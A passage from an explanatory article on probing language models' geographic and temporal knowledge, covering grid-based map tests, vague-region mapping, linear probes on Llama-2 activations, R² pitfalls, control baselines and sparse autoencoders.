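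Balanced accuracy also depends on the probability above which the researcher counts a point as land. Suppose a model gives every point a land probability above 50%, but gives land points slightly higher probabilities than water points. With a cutoff of 50%, its balanced accuracy is 50%, although its answers contain a faint map. To detect the map, a researcher can pair land points with water points and count how often the land point has the higher probability. This is the same calculation as the measure K for hidden knowledge. It would also test the comparison with turning up the contrast, because a change that only made a model more confident would keep the points in the same order.

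The method works for properties with more than two values. In *The World As Large Language Models See It*, Abbasi, Weinberger and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 840 points in Austria, spaced 10 km apart. GPT-4o named the correct federal state for 81% of the points and Gemini for 86%. GPT-4o did worst in the state of Salzburg, where it got more than half the points wrong.

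They also built elevation maps, using the median of five answers for each point. Both models captured the general shape of the terrain but underestimated its height, GPT-4o by 114 metres on average and Gemini by 44. Gemini's average error is smaller only because its overestimates and underestimates cancel out more. Its errors were more spread out, and its typical error, which combines the average and the spread, was about 396 metres, compared with 362 for GPT-4o.

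Repeating a question doesn't reveal an error that the model makes every time. When Abbasi and colleagues asked Gemini 100 times for the coordinates of a monument in Innsbruck, the answers clustered tightly around a point 316 metres too far north.

### Memorised coordinates

One reader of the land-or-water post asked whether the maps come only from geographic data in the training text, which would make them less impressive. Another objected that this text probably included large public tables of coordinates, such as GeoNames and OpenStreetMap. On this view, the maps show which patterns the model retained from those tables, and calling them the model's view of the Earth overstates what it has learned.

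Henry told the first reader that he couldn't be sure what the training text contained, but that the exact question is very unlikely to appear in it. He added that a model that had memorised the positions of towns would show spikes of land around populated places, whereas the small models produce large, smooth ellipses. He takes this as evidence of compression, with the network storing something like the rough outline of a continent instead of separate points. He also infers that it has some notion of geographical distance and treats continents as natural units.

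The smooth shapes are good evidence that small models interpolate, giving similar answers for nearby coordinates, but weaker evidence for the rest of the explanation. Almost any smooth function of two numbers, fitted to scattered examples of land, would produce blobs, and the model could compute one from the digits without connecting the blob to anything it has learned about Africa. A lack of space doesn't fully explain the blobs either. Recording land or water for all 16,200 points takes less than two kilobytes, which even the smallest model could hold. Training probably rewarded other knowledge more.

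The reply also applies mainly to small models. A larger model could draw a sharp coastline by memorising far more detail, and henry himself suspects that OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 on artificially generated geographic data.

One reader tried giving locations in what3words, a service that assigns three words to each small square of the Earth's surface. Neighbouring squares have unrelated words, so a model can't interpolate between them. GPT-5 concluded that an address in Westminster was probably at sea, even with web search on. This is a single case, but it fits the idea that models rely on the numerical order of coordinates.

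One Qwen map has a cross along the points where latitude and longitude are the same number, such as 15° N, 15° E and 20° N, 20° E, both in Chad. No coastline follows this cross, so the model must be responding to the repeated number.

Handling coordinates may therefore be a separate skill from knowing geography. *GPSBench* (2026) tested 14 models on calculations with coordinates and on tasks that combine coordinates with knowledge of the world. Twelve did better on the combined tasks, and the average advantage across all 14 was 9.9 percentage points, though those tasks may simply be easier. Still, we can't attribute a poor map entirely to ignorance of where land is. Larger models did better here too, with overall accuracy in the Qwen family rising from 40.2% at 8 billion parameters to 62.5% at 235 billion.

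### Regions without fixed borders

Many regions that people talk about, such as the Levant or the Bible Belt, have no official boundary. *Geo-Alignment of Vague Cognitive Regions* (Karimi, Janowicz and colleagues, 2026) adapted the grid method to such regions and tested it on the Alps, Northern and Southern California, Kashmir and the Sahara.

The researchers divided each study area into squares of 20 by 20 km and gave the models the coordinates of each square's centre. One prompt asked whether the point was inside the region, with "True" or "False" as the only allowed answers. Another asked how similar the place was to the region, on a scale from 0 to 1. For California, the models had to choose between north and south. The researchers set the temperature to 0 and tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they left Gemini out for the Sahara because running it on all 52,753 squares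 there would have cost too much.

To map the Levant this way, a researcher would choose a study area that extends well past the region's likely borders, perhaps including Cyprus, southern Turkey and western Iraq. If the study area is too small, the map can't show where the region ends.

For most of these regions, no correct map exists to compare with, so Karimi and colleagues mainly compared the models with each other. If A and B are the sets of squares that two models place in the region, the Jaccard index is

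J = (squares in both A and B) / (squares in A or B).

They also report the Dice coefficient, which adds no information beyond J because it equals 2J / (1 + J). For the similarity scores, they use the correlation between models and also Moran's I, which is close to 1 if neighbouring squares have similar scores and close to 0 if the scores are scattered at random.

| Region | Jaccard index between models | Correlation between models | Moran's I of each model |
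|---|---|---|---|
| California | 0.79–0.87 | 0.87–0.93 | 0.91–0.96 |
| Alps | 0.53–0.60 | 0.82–0.86 | 0.87–0.95 |
| Kashmir | 0.23–0.64 | 0.14–0.47 | 0.33–0.90 |
| Sahara (two models) | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.86 and 0.94 |

Karimi and colleagues conclude that models represent well-documented regions more consistently than contested or thinly documented ones. They link the strong agreement on California to its prominence in English-language text, and the weak agreement on Kashmir to competing political accounts of the region.

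This may be true, but the design of the study also favours California and the Alps. A model can divide California quite well just by checking whether each latitude is above or below about 36. The Jaccard index also tends to be higher when a region fills more of the study area. Two models that each picked half the squares at random would have an index of about 0.33, compared with about 0.05 if each picked a tenth. The study area for the Alps included all of France, Germany and Italy, so it contained places as far away as Hamburg, which are easy to score and raise the correlation. The Kashmir area extended only 100 km beyond the core region, so a larger share of its squares were difficult.

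Moran's I measures how smooth a map is, not how accurate it is. DeepSeek's map of Kashmir scored 0.90, although Karimi and colleagues judged that the model couldn't outline the region effectively. Gemini's map scored 0.33, which means its similarity scores jumped from square to square. This noise could also explain why GPT-4o and Gemini agreed fairly well on which squares belong to Kashmir (0.64) while their similarity scores barely correlated (0.25).

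The similarity prompt has its own problem, because a place can resemble a region without being part of it. The Pyrenees have high peaks and ski resorts, so a model could reasonably call them similar to the Alps. When a model's probabilities are available, using the probability of "True" after the first prompt would be better, as in the land-or-water experiment.

Only California had a survey of people's views to compare with. Karimi and colleagues averaged the three models' scores and placed the resulting map beside the survey's, but did not report a measure of how closely the two match. Anyone running a survey for the Levant would have to decide whom to ask, since people in Beirut and Boston may draw the region differently.

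GPT-4o's map of the Sahara also has a flaw, a diagonal line that may be the same kind of error as the cross in the Qwen map. Karimi and colleagues think the line could be independent of the question asked. A researcher could test this by asking several unrelated questions about the same grid and checking whether the line appears each time.

### Memory and generalisation in two cities

Researchers can't settle the objection about memorised coordinates with an ordinary pretrained model, because they rarely know which places its training text described. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* by training models on some parts of a city and testing them on others.

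They collected more than 220,000 short descriptions, such as "five-minute walk from the beach", from Airbnb listings in each of Los Angeles and London, and paired them with the listings' coordinates. They then divided each city into squares, about 550 metres wide in Los Angeles and 1.2 km in London, and withheld a random fifth of the squares from training. They tested memory by having the model describe locations from the training set, and what they call spatial generalisation by having it describe locations in the withheld squares.

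Chu and colleagues tested three models before this training, from the GPT-OSS, Qwen and Gemma families, and scored each generated description by its similarity to the real ones. GPT-OSS and Qwen scored below a baseline of randomly chosen descriptions from the same city. Gemma scored close to the baseline in Los Angeles and slightly above it in London. They conclude that the pretrained models contain little street-scale knowledge of these cities.

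However, the random descriptions, unlike those from the untrained models, were already in the style of the correct answers. An accurate description in a different style would score badly.

After training, the best way to give the location depended on the test. The table shows the main similarity score, averaged over the three models and multiplied by 100.

| How the model receives the location | Los Angeles, seen | Los Angeles, withheld | London, seen | London, withheld |
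|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of the grid square | 53.9 | 49.1 | 55.9 | 51.8 |
| Geohash, a code in which nearby places often share their first characters | 55.3 | 53.8 | 57.3 | 54.0 |
| Coordinates as text | 55.9 | 53.7 | 57.8 | 55.7 |
| Continuous vector | 55.4 | 54.7 | 57.3 | 56.1 |
| Text and vector together | 55.5 | 54.6 | 57.6 | 56.1 |
| No model, descriptions from the four nearest training locations | – | 52.1 | – | 53.1 |

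Coordinates written as text worked best for locations the models had seen. A string with six decimal places is almost a unique name for a listing, so a model can learn to associate a description with it. But strings for nearby places can split into quite different tokens. The continuous vector, a list of 144 numbers computed from the position, is similar for nearby places. It beat text on this score at withheld locations for all three models in both cities.

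The vector's advantage is small, at 1.0 point in Los Angeles and 0.4 in London. Chu and colleagues don't report how much these scores vary between training runs, so the London figure alone would be weak evidence. The vector did better in all six comparisons, which is better evidence. Its advantage also tended to grow with distance from the nearest training location.

All the formats except grid numbers beat copying from the four nearest locations, so the models learned to do more than copy from nearby locations. Grid numbers are a useful control because the number of a withheld square was new to the model and gave it almost no information about the location. GPT-OSS still scored 49.2 on these squares in Los Angeles, compared with 40.5 before training. With text coordinates at seen locations, it scored 55.8. More than half of the improvement from 40.5 to 55.8 is therefore possible with almost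 no information about the location, presumably because the model learned the style of Airbnb descriptions.

The experiment also doesn't fully separate generalisation from knowledge gained in pretraining. A model that had already learned where Santa Monica's beach is could describe a withheld square nearby from that knowledge. Training on an invented city would rule that out. Even then, the test would measure how well a model can learn a map from examples, not the map it already has from pretraining.

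### Switching off tools

All these methods assume that the answers come from the network rather than from tools such as web search, online maps or code. A system that checks each point against a coastline database will produce an excellent land-or-water map, but its accuracy will come from the database. Janowicz and colleagues warn that tools can hide weaknesses in a model's own representation, which may surface in a later task where the system doesn't use those tools.

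The safest way to exclude tools is to run an open-weight model on a computer without internet access or any program that would execute code the model writes. With a closed model, a researcher should use the developer's programming interface instead of the consumer app, provide no tools, disable any built-in search or code execution, and check the records of each response for tool calls. Telling the model not to use tools isn't enough, because it may not comply. Reading the probabilities of the first token or allowing only a one-word answer also helps, because it leaves the model no room to write a program.

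A short token limit also prevents the model from reasoning in text before it answers. Some models don't let users switch reasoning off, and Karimi and colleagues had to raise Gemini's limit from 10 tokens to 100 because it began to reason and ran out of space. Reasoning without tools still draws on the network's own knowledge, but the resulting map shows what the model can work out rather than what it can produce in a single step. For example, a model might recall that N'Djamena is at 12° N, 15° E and work out that a nearby point must be on land.

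Information in the prompt can have the same effect as a tool. *GeoLLM* (2023) found that models struggled to identify places from coordinates alone, so it added the address and the ten nearest places from OpenStreetMap to the prompt. This makes sense for predicting quantities such as population density, where the aim is to use what the model knows about named places, but in a land-or-water test a street address would give away the answer.

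Even when the model can't use tools, reasoning or extra information, the map depends on its ability to read coordinates and answer in words. Probes don't need the model to answer in words, because they read positions directly from its activations.

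## Reading places and dates from a model's activations

To test what a model represents about geography, a researcher runs place names through it, saves the activations and fits a regression, called a probe, that predicts each place's latitude and longitude from them. Fitting the probe requires the true coordinates of thousands of places, so it is hard to tell how much of the geography was already in the activations and how much the probe learned from those coordinates.

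### Fitting a probe

1. Collect place names with known coordinates and set some aside for testing. Closely related places, such as the buildings of one university, should all go on the same side of the split.
2. Run each name through the model and save the activations at the name's last token, in every layer. Attention only passes information forward, so the last token is the only one whose activations can reflect the whole name.
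3. Fit a separate regression for each layer, and choose the layer that does best on a validation set drawn from the training places. Choosing it by its score on the test places would make the result look too good.
4. Predict the coordinates of the test places and compare them with the true ones.

The usual method is ridge regression. Let A be a matrix with one row of activations per place, and Y a matrix with the places' latitudes and longitudes, both with their averages subtracted. The probe's weights are

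W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY,

and its predictions are AW. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a penalty on large weights, which the researcher sets by cross-validation on the training places. The penalty matters because a layer of Llama-2-7B has 4,096 activations per token. With that many weights for each coordinate, an unpenalised probe could fit accidents of the training places.

The standard score is R², the share of the variance in the true coordinates that the predictions account for:

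R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is a true coordinate, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. A negative score is worse than guessing the average.

### Maps and timelines in Llama-2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) applied this procedure to the base versions of Llama-2 and to six smaller Pythia models. They used 39,585 places from around the world, 29,997 in the United States and 19,838 in New York City. For time, they used the death years of 37,539 historical figures, the release dates of 31,321 songs, films and books, and the publication dates of 28,389 *New York Times* headlines. The table gives R² on held-out items, using activations from 60% of the way through each model's layers.

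| Model | World | United States | New York City | Historical figures | Songs, films and books | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.219 | 0.785 | 0.788 | 0.564 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.237 | 0.804 | 0.806 | 0.645 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 | 0.835 | 0.885 | 0.746 |

Accuracy rose steadily through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Larger models did better. The Llama-2 models also did much better than the Pythia models, and Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that this is because Llama-2 was trained on about 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion.

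Asking for the latitude and longitude in the prompt made almost no difference to the accuracy, so the model's activations reflect a location even when the prompt doesn't ask for one. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the accuracy.

A non-linear probe, a neural network with 256 neurons, did little better than the linear probe. It raised Llama-2-70B's R² from 0.911 to 0.926 on the world dataset and did worse on the New York dataset. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as strong evidence that the models represent space and time linearly, or at least that a linear function can read them. However, *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) found that in language models trained on local descriptions of places, a linear probe could recover positions but a non-linear one was more accurate.

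### A globe instead of an atlas

Latitude and longitude flatten the Earth, so two neighbouring islands on either side of the 180th meridian have longitudes almost 360 degrees apart. jacob_drori (2024), in *There is a globe in your LLM*, avoided this by training probes to predict each place's position in three dimensions. On a globe with a radius of 1, the coordinates are

x = cos(lat) cos(lon), y = cos(lat) sin(lon), z = sin(lat),

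which puts N'Djamena at about (0.94, 0.25, 0.21).

The model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the places came from Gurnee and Tegmark's world dataset. For the fifth of places held out for testing, the predicted position was on average 535 miles (about 860 km) from the true one, measured in a straight line through the Earth. This is roughly the distance from Paris to Berlin. jacob_drori excluded about 7,000 of the 40,000 places because the model named the wrong country for them. The average error would probably be higher with those places included.

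The success of both probes is weak evidence that the model stores either an atlas or a globe. If the activations only identify the country, a linear probe can assign any numbers to each country. It could produce an atlas, a globe or a map with the continents rearranged, depending on the researcher's labels. The globe probe's success does show that the activations contain more information about location than one direction for latitude and one for longitude. A linear probe could not compute the globe's coordinates from those two directions alone, because the coordinates are sines, cosines and their products.

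### A high R² from continents alone

If a probe has learned only which continent each city is in, its best estimate of a city's longitude is the average longitude of the cities on that continent.

| City | True longitude | Predicted longitude | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima | −77 | −57 | 20 |
| Buenos Aires | −58 | −57 | 1 |
| Recife | −35 | −57 | 22 |
| Dakar | −17 | 12 | 29 |
| N'Djamena | 15 | 12 | 3 |
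| Nairobi | 37 | 12 | 25 |
| Delhi | 77 | 111 | 34 |
| Beijing | 116 | 111 | 5 |
| Tokyo | 140 | 111 | 29 |

The squared errors add up to 4,382. The squared distances from the overall average of 22 degrees add up to 47,030, so R² is 1 − 4,382 / 47,030, or 0.91. This is the same as Llama-2-70B's score on the world dataset. Yet the probe puts Dakar in eastern Niger, about 3,100 km from its real location, and Delhi in central China. It can't be used to tell which of two African cities is further east.

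The same thing happens with real data. Barenholtz found that predicting the average coordinates of each place's country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. The probe on Llama-2-7B scored 0.88 for both. When he replaced each of the probe's predictions with its average prediction for the place's true country, its R² rose to 0.93 and 0.94. A probe can therefore reach an R² of 0.9 even if the model represents the country of nearly every place but very little about where places are within their countries.

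R² and the median error in kilometres give different information, so neither is enough by itself. On the places they have in common, static vectors for Wikipedia entries and the activations of Pythia-2.8B have almost the same R², about 0.79, but Pythia's median error is 1,192 km, about half that of the static vectors. R² depends on squared errors, so a few badly misplaced towns can lower it a great deal while hardly changing the median.

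R² also depends on how spread out the places are. The typical error (the root mean square) is √(1 − R²) times the spread of the true values. For Llama-2-70B, the error is about 30% of the spread on the world dataset and 80% in New York. But in distance, the error in New York may be less than ten kilometres, while the error on the world dataset is well over a thousand.

A third measure is the correlation between true and predicted positions within each country, after subtracting the country's averages. A probe that recovers only the country scores zero. Llama-2-7B scored 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe static word vectors.

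The same problem is worse for dates. The historical figures span nearly 2,800 years, so a predictor given only the century of death has an R² that rounds to 1.00. Llama-2-7B's median error was 95 years, and among figures who died in the same century, its predictions barely correlated with the true dates (0.12).

### Baselines and control labels

One baseline is an untrained model with the same architecture but random weights. Its activations still depend on the tokens in the name, so a probe can learn that names with "San" or "ville" tend to come from certain countries. The probe's accuracy on the untrained model is therefore not evidence of knowledge gained in training. This baseline is especially important when names contain their own location. About a quarter of the names in the world dataset ended with a state or province, such as "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark changed them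 to the form "Iowa's Dallas County" to avoid probing the state's token. But attention can still carry "Iowa" to the last token, even in an untrained network.

Static word vectors are a harder baseline to beat, because they contain associations learned from text. As described earlier, they account for 50–59% of the variance in the coordinates. Barenholtz also probed the input vectors that Llama-2-7B assigns to tokens, before any layer has processed them. Averaged over each name's tokens, these vectors gave an R² of 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude. The layers therefore add about 0.3 to R², a substantial gain, though most of it comes from placing towns in the right country.

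A different kind of control tests the probe instead of the model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) describes one. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to label words as nouns, verbs and so on from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave each distinct word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels. Because the labels are random, a probe can only learn them by memorising which word goes with which label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

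| Probe | Accuracy on real labels | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate, but the neural network probe can memorise nearly anything, so its high score is less informative about ELMo. This is one reason to prefer linear probes.

The test needs changing before it works for places. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, the same words occurred in both the training and test sentences, so memorising them helped. Each place appears in a list only once, so memorising the training places doesn't help with the test places. If a researcher only shuffles the coordinates, even a probe that has memorised every training place should score about zero on the test places, so the control is of little use.

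*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls that could be adapted to geography. Its probes predict whether copying an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will succeed. Activations from early steps succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising the step. The first control gives all activations from the same step the same random label. The second shuffles the real labels among activations from the same step. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, so they use information beyond the step.

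For places, a researcher could use the country in place of the step, assigning each country a random point on the map and giving all its towns that point's coordinates. If the probe still predicts those positions well, it can learn any arrangement of countries, so its accuracy on the real map would not be evidence that the model represents where countries actually are. Shuffling coordinates among the towns within each country would then test what the probe reads beyond country membership.

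*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probing needs controlled baselines but objects that control tasks, because their labels are random, are trivial and unlike natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in a control task it always has the same label. The best method for such a task is to memorise each word's label and guess the most common label for unfamiliar words. A probe's failure to memorise also doesn't prove that it reads what the researcher has in mind, since the continent-only probe above could have excellent selectivity.

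### Holding out whole regions

Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether a probe was only adding up country features. They removed every place in one country from the training data, checked where the probe put those places, and repeated this for the other countries. For each place, they measured the proximity error, which is the share of other places whose predicted positions are closer to the place's true location than its own predicted position is. If N'Djamena has a proximity error of 0.07, the probe puts 7% of other places closer to the real N'Djamena than it puts N'Djamena.

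For Llama-2-70B, the average error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the probe's training data excluded other places in the same country. Random guesses would score 0.5. The probe usually put the missing country in roughly the right direction but the wrong place. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has spatial features of its own, and suggest that the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude.

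They acknowledge that broader features could give the same result. If the model has features for "Africa", "French-speaking" and "desert", a probe can place Chad in about the right area without training on any town there. Leaving entire continents out of the training data makes such features less useful to the probe. When Barenholtz did this, probes on every representation did worse than guessing the average of the held-out coordinates. For Llama-2-7B, R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. With the Americas left out, its median error in longitude was over 150 degrees.

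This weakens the claim that the probe simply reads off a map, but it isn't decisive. A probe that has seen hardly any places at American longitudes has to extrapolate. If the map is curved within the activations, a linear probe can be accurate where it has examples and still extrapolate badly. There is some evidence that the map is curved. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fitted curved surfaces to the activations of Llama-2-7B, using 17,381 places in the mainland United States, and a curve for the release dates of 29,503 works.

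Language models did better with dates. When Barenholtz left out whole periods of history, Llama-2-7B had an R² of 0.19 and Pythia-2.8B 0.11, while the static vectors all scored below zero. A score of 0.19 is poor, but it is still better than the static vectors' scores, and the language models had no such advantage with continents.

### Spatial patterns without a coordinate probe

A researcher can also look for geography in the activations without training a probe on coordinates. De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025), in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, took one neuron at a time, plotted its activation for every place on a map and checked whether nearby places had similar values. They used Moran's I, the measure of smoothness mentioned earlier for maps of vague regions:

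I = (n / Σwᵢⱼ) × Σwᵢⱼ(xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)².

Here xᵢ is the neuron's activation for place i, x̄ is the average activation over all n places, and wᵢⱼ is positive if places i and j are neighbours and zero otherwise. If a neuron's activation is above average for one town and for the towns around it, the products are positive and I is high.

One study ran 6,294 place names from the United Kingdom, 9,959 from Italy and 4,090 from New York and three neighbouring states through Mistral-7B-Instruct, and averaged the activations over all the tokens in each prompt. In the three layers examined, 1,841 of the 12,288 neurons (15%) had a significant Moran's I, a measure of how similar the values for nearby places are, of at least 0.3. One of these neurons had activations that rose from northern to southern Italy, but it was also very active for New York State and Northern Ireland, so it doesn't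 represent a single place or direction.

The prompts explain part of this. Every prompt included a region, as in "Liverpool, New York", to distinguish places with the same name, such as Liverpool in England and Liverpool in New York. A neuron that responds to the words "New York" will have high values all over New York State, and because the activations are averaged over tokens, those words always affect the result. De Sabbata and colleagues expected this and looked for patterns on a different scale from the regions in the prompts. The gradient across Italy is better evidence, because the prompts named provinces but never "the north" or "the south". Still, all the towns in a province share its name. A control could keep the province names and shuffle the towns within each province. If Moran's I stayed the same, the neuron would be responding to provinces.

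Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder to separate meanings that were mixed together in the activations. This second network rewrites the activations as a longer list of features, most of them zero for any given input. One feature was active across southern Italy and almost nowhere else in the data. Another was active in large cities, including London, New York and Milan. A third was active in both north-eastern Italy and north-western England. They wondered whether the history of Venice and Liverpool as ports could explain it, but Genoa, which has a similar history, did not activate it.

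Only 67 of the 32,768 features (0.2%) passed the test for a spatial pattern. De Sabbata and colleagues suggest that the model spreads geographical information thinly, but their figures allow another interpretation, that the percentage is low mostly because the autoencoder was much too large for about 20,000 short prompts. They report that 99.53% of the features were zero for every place name, so only about 154 were ever active, and more than 40% of those had a spatial pattern.

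### Differences between models, regions and languages

Probe performance seems to depend on training data as well as model size. De Sabbata and colleagues cite Godey and others, who applied Gurnee and Tegmark's method to a wider set of small models and found that probes did better when the training data contained more geographical information.

Comparisons between regions need care because the standard dataset covers the world unevenly. It comes from English Wikipedia, and Gurnee and Tegmark warn that it favours English-speaking countries and contains an unusual number of British railway stations. In the part that Barenholtz divided by continent, only about 7% of the places are in Africa, fewer than in Oceania. A single R² for the world would barely change if a model improved greatly on African places. Reporting the median error for each region would solve this, preferably with the same number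 of places from each.

Such figures could also help explain differences in models' answers. In *GPSBench*, accuracy averaged over all its tasks ranged from 66.4% for North America to 55.8% for East Asia. *GPSBench* attributes this gap to uneven knowledge of places, not weak calculation. If so, probes should also be less accurate for East Asia. Similar probe accuracy in both regions would suggest that the models have the information but fail to use it in their answers.

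De Sabbata and colleagues list other languages and local place names among the questions for later work. A simple test would be to fit a probe on English names and apply it, without refitting, to the same places' names in Arabic or French. If it worked, the model would arrange locations the same way in both languages. If the English probe failed on Arabic names but a new probe fitted to them worked, the model would hold the information in both languages but arrange it differently.

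For models whose weights are secret, some companies offer embeddings, vectors that a separate model computes for a whole text. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, needed only these vectors and a few examples. They choose pairs of texts from opposite ends of a scale, such as early and late speeches, and add up the differences between the vectors in each pair. The result is an axis d, and a text with vector c gets the score

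cos(c, d) = c·d / (‖c‖ ‖d‖).

They report that these scores recover meaningful chronological and geographical order. To check the results for dates, they also built axes from randomly chosen news days, which should put the texts in no particular order. The method can't give a position in kilometres, and a north-south axis could also reflect climate or wealth. The results describe the companies' embedding models, which may differ from their chat models.

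A model can also get a map from its input. Chu and colleagues trained models on Airbnb descriptions and report that probes found signs of spatially organised activations in models that received locations as continuous vectors. Those vectors already place nearby locations close together, so by Li and colleagues' criteria the map counts as learned only to the extent that it goes beyond the input.

### Organised map or word associations

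Gurnee and Tegmark present their results as evidence against the view that language models learn only "an enormous collection of superficial statistics". They believe the models have coherent representations that could form part of a world model. The main objection is that superficial statistics may be enough to produce the same map. A commenter on the globe post made this point, and two 2026 papers develop it in detail.

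*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, by Karkada and colleagues, explains how it could happen. Suppose that how often two place names appear together depends only on the distance between the places:

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) C(dᵢⱼ).

P(i) and P(j) are the frequencies of the two names, dᵢⱼ is the distance between the places, and C is larger for shorter distances. Chad and Niger would then appear together more often than by chance, and Chad and Peru less often. Methods that build static word vectors take a table of these departures from chance for all pairs of words and compress it, keeping the strongest patterns.

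When the table depends only on distance, those patterns are waves across the map. A slow wave might be high in the east and low in the west, and faster waves add detail. A linear probe can then recover a position by adding up waves. For places spread evenly around the equator, with longitude x running from −1 to 1, the sum is

x = (2/π)(sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …).

The first wave alone gives an R² of 0.61, the first three give 0.83 and the first ten give 0.94. A probe can therefore score well on vectors that contain no direction for longitude itself. The globe's coordinates would be easier to read, because on the equator they are the slowest pair of waves. Comparing the atlas and globe probes on the same places would test this prediction.

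Karkada and colleagues checked the theory on the 48 contiguous US states. They calculated the patterns that would arise if co-occurrence depended only on the distance between the states' centres. These patterns looked similar to those in word vectors and in a language model's activations.

The map doesn't depend on place names appearing together, either. When Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence of two months from their table, the months' vectors still formed a circle in the right order. Seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" were enough to reconstruct it. They argue that the same applies to geography. Barenholtz lists words that could have this effect for places. The vectors of southern places are closer to "dengue", those of eastern places to British spellings such as "organising", and those of western places to American universities.

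Barenholtz also took Llama-2-7B's activations and removed everything a linear function of the static vectors could predict. This removed a third or less of the variation in the activations but cut the probe's R² from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing the same amount of variation at random made almost no difference. So most of the information the probe uses is also present in word associations.

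One result in Barenholtz's appendix is stronger evidence than his summary suggests that a language model's activations contain geographic information missing from static vectors. After he removed all information about countries from Llama-2-7B's activations and fitted a new probe, the correlation between predicted and true positions within countries rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude. The original probe probably fitted mainly the differences between countries, which account for most of the variance. When he also removed the remaining static structure, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. The activations therefore contain a fair amount of information about where a town is within its country, and most of it is not in the static vectors.

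Barenholtz points out that this still doesn't settle the matter, because a language model could have learned richer word associations from more text. For example, towns in southern Chad appear with different rivers, crops and peoples than towns in the north. Unlike a static vector, a language model can also use context.

Other evidence avoids stored associations by using objects with no fixed location. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) trained probes on an artificial dataset of object positions and report that the models encode these positions linearly and use them. A model can't work out whether a particular cup is to the left of a particular box from the words that usually appear near "cup", so this result supports the claim that models build spatial representations from context. It has less bearing on whether their knowledge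 of real places, such as Chad, is organized like a map.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating where a representation comes from and what form it takes as the same question. Karkada and colleagues explain where the geometry comes from, and they think models use it. An accurate map drawn from a table of distances is still a map, and a network could similarly derive one from word statistics and use it to answer questions. Given the static baselines, a successful probe alone does not establish that a model's representation goes beyond such statistics.

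The most informative tests would separate a place's location from its associations. Barenholtz suggests using items whose described location differs from the one their names suggest. For example, a prompt could describe a town called Nouvelle-Marseille, with bakeries and a French street plan, and mention once that it is a day's drive south of N'Djamena. Word associations would be a poor explanation if a probe on the last token placed the town in southern Chad, but the model would be relying on them if the probe placed it in France.

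### What a probe leaves out

The researcher supplies every place name and counts N'Djamena and Paris equally, so a probe doesn't measure how often a model mentions each place.

A probe can also underestimate what a model represents, although Gurnee and Tegmark describe its accuracy as an approximate upper bound. Removing country information improved accuracy within countries, which shows that an ordinary probe can miss a lot of the information in the activations. Models may also do better when they answer in words. In the French experiment described earlier, the best model's average error was 87 km, compared with the probe's median error of about 760 km for the older Llama-2-7B. The comparison is only suggestive because the models and places differ, but a model may compute much of a coordinate while it writes the answer, after the point where the probe reads its activations.

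A probe may find a map that the model doesn't use. Gurnee and Tegmark found single neurons whose weights were similar to the probe's directions and whose activity tracked the locations of both cities and natural landmarks. These neurons formed during training without anyone supplying coordinates, which makes it more plausible that the network uses location. But a correlation between a neuron's activity and latitude doesn't show that the model's output depends on that neuron. Researchers can test this by intervening on the activations and checking how the model's answers change.

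## Finding a model's own concepts and testing whether it uses them

A probe for latitude can only find latitude, because the researcher supplies the labels. If a network groups places by something else, such as colonial history or the river they lie on, researchers will miss it unless they think to test for it. Sparse autoencoders, which De Sabbata and colleagues applied to place names, avoid this problem because they find features without labels. But features, like probes, can reveal information that the model never uses, so researchers need to test both with interventions.

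### How a sparse autoencoder works

A layer may compute only a few thousand numbers for each token, yet it seems to represent far more concepts than that. One explanation is that each concept has its own direction in activation space and that the directions overlap slightly. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few concepts are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. It rebuilds an activation vector x as

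x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is how strongly the feature is active, and b is a constant vector. The strength is

fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ·x + cᵢ),

so a feature stays off unless x points far enough along wᵢ. Training adjusts all these vectors and constants to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖.

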